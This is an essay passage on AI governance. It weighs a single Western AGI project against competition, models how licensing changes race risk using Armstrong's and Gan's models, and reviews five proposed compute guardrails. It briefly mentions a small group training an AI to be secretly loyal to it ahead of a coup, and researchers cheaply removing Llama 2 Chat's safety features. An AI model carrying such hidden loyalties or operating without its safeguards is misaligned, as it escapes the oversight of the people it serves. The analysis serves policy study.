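Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the extreme case, in which Western countries combine all their AGI development in one project. That would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also make a race between several companies less intense. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling chips might increase the Western lead and leave more time for safety, but China might respond by creating a single project too. A single Western project would be easier to protect from theft,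 but it would also be a more attractive target.

The effect on power is easier to predict. Competitors have the skill to detect wrongdoing at an AI company and a reason to expose it. Without them, Forethought argues, a small group could more easily train an AI to be secretly loyal to that group, perhaps in preparation for a coup. A project without competitors would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind. Other companies could get the right to adapt and sell its models, but whoever ran the project could later take that right away.

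Forethought concludes that a single project would "probably" do more harm than good but calls this very uncertain. Its later note *AGI and World Government* says that if the first AGI project could turn into a world government, a temporary project run by a coalition of democracies would be better than one run by a company or a single country.

In a 2026 essay quoted by Platformer, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that competition is a safeguard because people and institutions with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but rivals do sometimes check each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for dangerous behaviour and published the results.

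### From ten developers to two

Suppose a licence is so expensive that only two of ten frontier developers can afford one. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which developers give up safety to win, can show how the risk changes. The friendly developers below have an enmity of 0.1, which means they hardly mind losing to each other. The hostile ones have the maximum enmity of 1. The highest possible capability, µ, is 2.

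| | Ten developers | Two developers |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly, each knows only its own capability | 5% | 10% |
| Friendly, all know everyone's capability | 22% | 5% |
| Hostile, each knows only its own capability | 82% | 33% |
| Hostile, all know everyone's capability | 82% | 42% |

The licence reduces the risk in every row except the top one, where it nearly doubles the risk. Developers that know only their own capability gamble when they are weak. With ten developers, a gambler rarely wins because the strongest is almost sure to be very capable, but with two, both may be weak. Armstrong and colleagues noticed this exception but still think that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams.

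Enmity matters as much as the number of developers. If the ten were friendly and the licence left two bitter enemies, the risk would rise from 5% to 33%, or from 22% to 42% if everyone's capability is known. With these values, a licence that leaves two fully hostile developers increases the risk if the enmity among the original ten was below about 0.2. A licence might itself increase enmity, for example if the government plans to renew only one of the two developers' licences.

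Gan's model supports a similar warning. If a head start counted for twice as much in a race between two laboratories, their hurdle would be 9.5%, higher than the 8.3% for three laboratories in the original contest. But a race between two has one clear advantage, which is that when the laboratories are level and one slows down a little, the other always slows down too. When one of ten level laboratories does so, the others slow down only if the winner's prize is worth more than 80 times what each laboratory is worth without it, and otherwise they speed up.

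Friendship between two developers therefore makes the race less dangerous, but they could also agree to keep prices high or stay quiet about each other's accidents. Hostile developers would readily expose each other's failures, but they also have the strongest reason to cut corners. A government would want developers to compete for customers and watch each other without racing to be first. A shared limit on the pace of development, with published audits, comes closer to that than a licence that only reduces the number of developers.

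The thought experiment also assumes that the other eight developers disappear. In reality, some would sell their chips to the two winners, and others would train models below the threshold or move abroad. If four of them continued in countries the regulator can't reach, the race would still have six developers, and the four might be less careful than before.

### Five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails to keep compute rules from doing this kind of damage. They say governments should exempt small-scale and non-AI computing, protect privacy, use compute controls only for harms that must be prevented in advance, review the controls regularly, and build legal safeguards into all of them.

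Exempting work below a compute limit does the most to prevent concentration. By one estimate, fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres, so a government can regulate frontier training without affecting ordinary computing. But exempt developers can work without supervision. Researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single graphics chip. As methods improve, more dangerous work will be possible below any fixed limit, but lowering the limit would subject universities and start-ups to regulation.

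Sastry and colleagues accept that some of this development will be impossible to govern, and suggest using the large, regulated systems to prepare defences against it while there is time. That plan works best if the regulated developers stay well ahead of everyone else, which is an argument for some entrenchment.

The privacy guardrail would limit identity checks to customers who buy very large amounts of computing power. Special hardware might eventually confirm that a training run obeyed the rules without revealing anything else, much as inspectors can verify a nuclear warhead without learning its design. This would make leaks less damaging and surveillance harder. But it would not weaken the regulator's power to decide who may train a model, because an official who learns only whether a run complied can still refuse a licence.

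Under the third guardrail, governments would control compute only to prevent harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, and would leave other harms to fines and lawsuits. That should stop officials from cutting off a developer's compute over a copyright dispute, for example. The guardrail doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe has to be before controls are justified, and an incumbent could describe almost any newcomer's open-weight model as a potential weapon.

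Sastry and colleagues want the controls reviewed at least once a year, covering both the thresholds and whether the rules achieve their aims. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold can gradually catch smaller companies unless regular reviews raise it. But raising it also exempts models that are as dangerous as before. Each review also gives companies another chance to lobby, and the largest can afford to take part every time.

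The legal safeguards would limit which controls a regulator may use, what information it may demand and from whom. They include public consultation, appeals to the courts, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors and public reports. They would make it harder for an official to punish a critic by taking away computing power. But large companies have more lawyers to use these procedures, and a government that wants to abuse its power may repeal them first. For these reasons, Forethought trusts competitors more than legal safeguards to prevent abuse.

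None of the five guardrails protects the number of developers. A licensing law could do so by giving a licence to every applicant that meets the safety standard, instead of setting a quota. In Gan's model, the law would also need a common speed limit, because otherwise each additional developer would make the race more dangerous.
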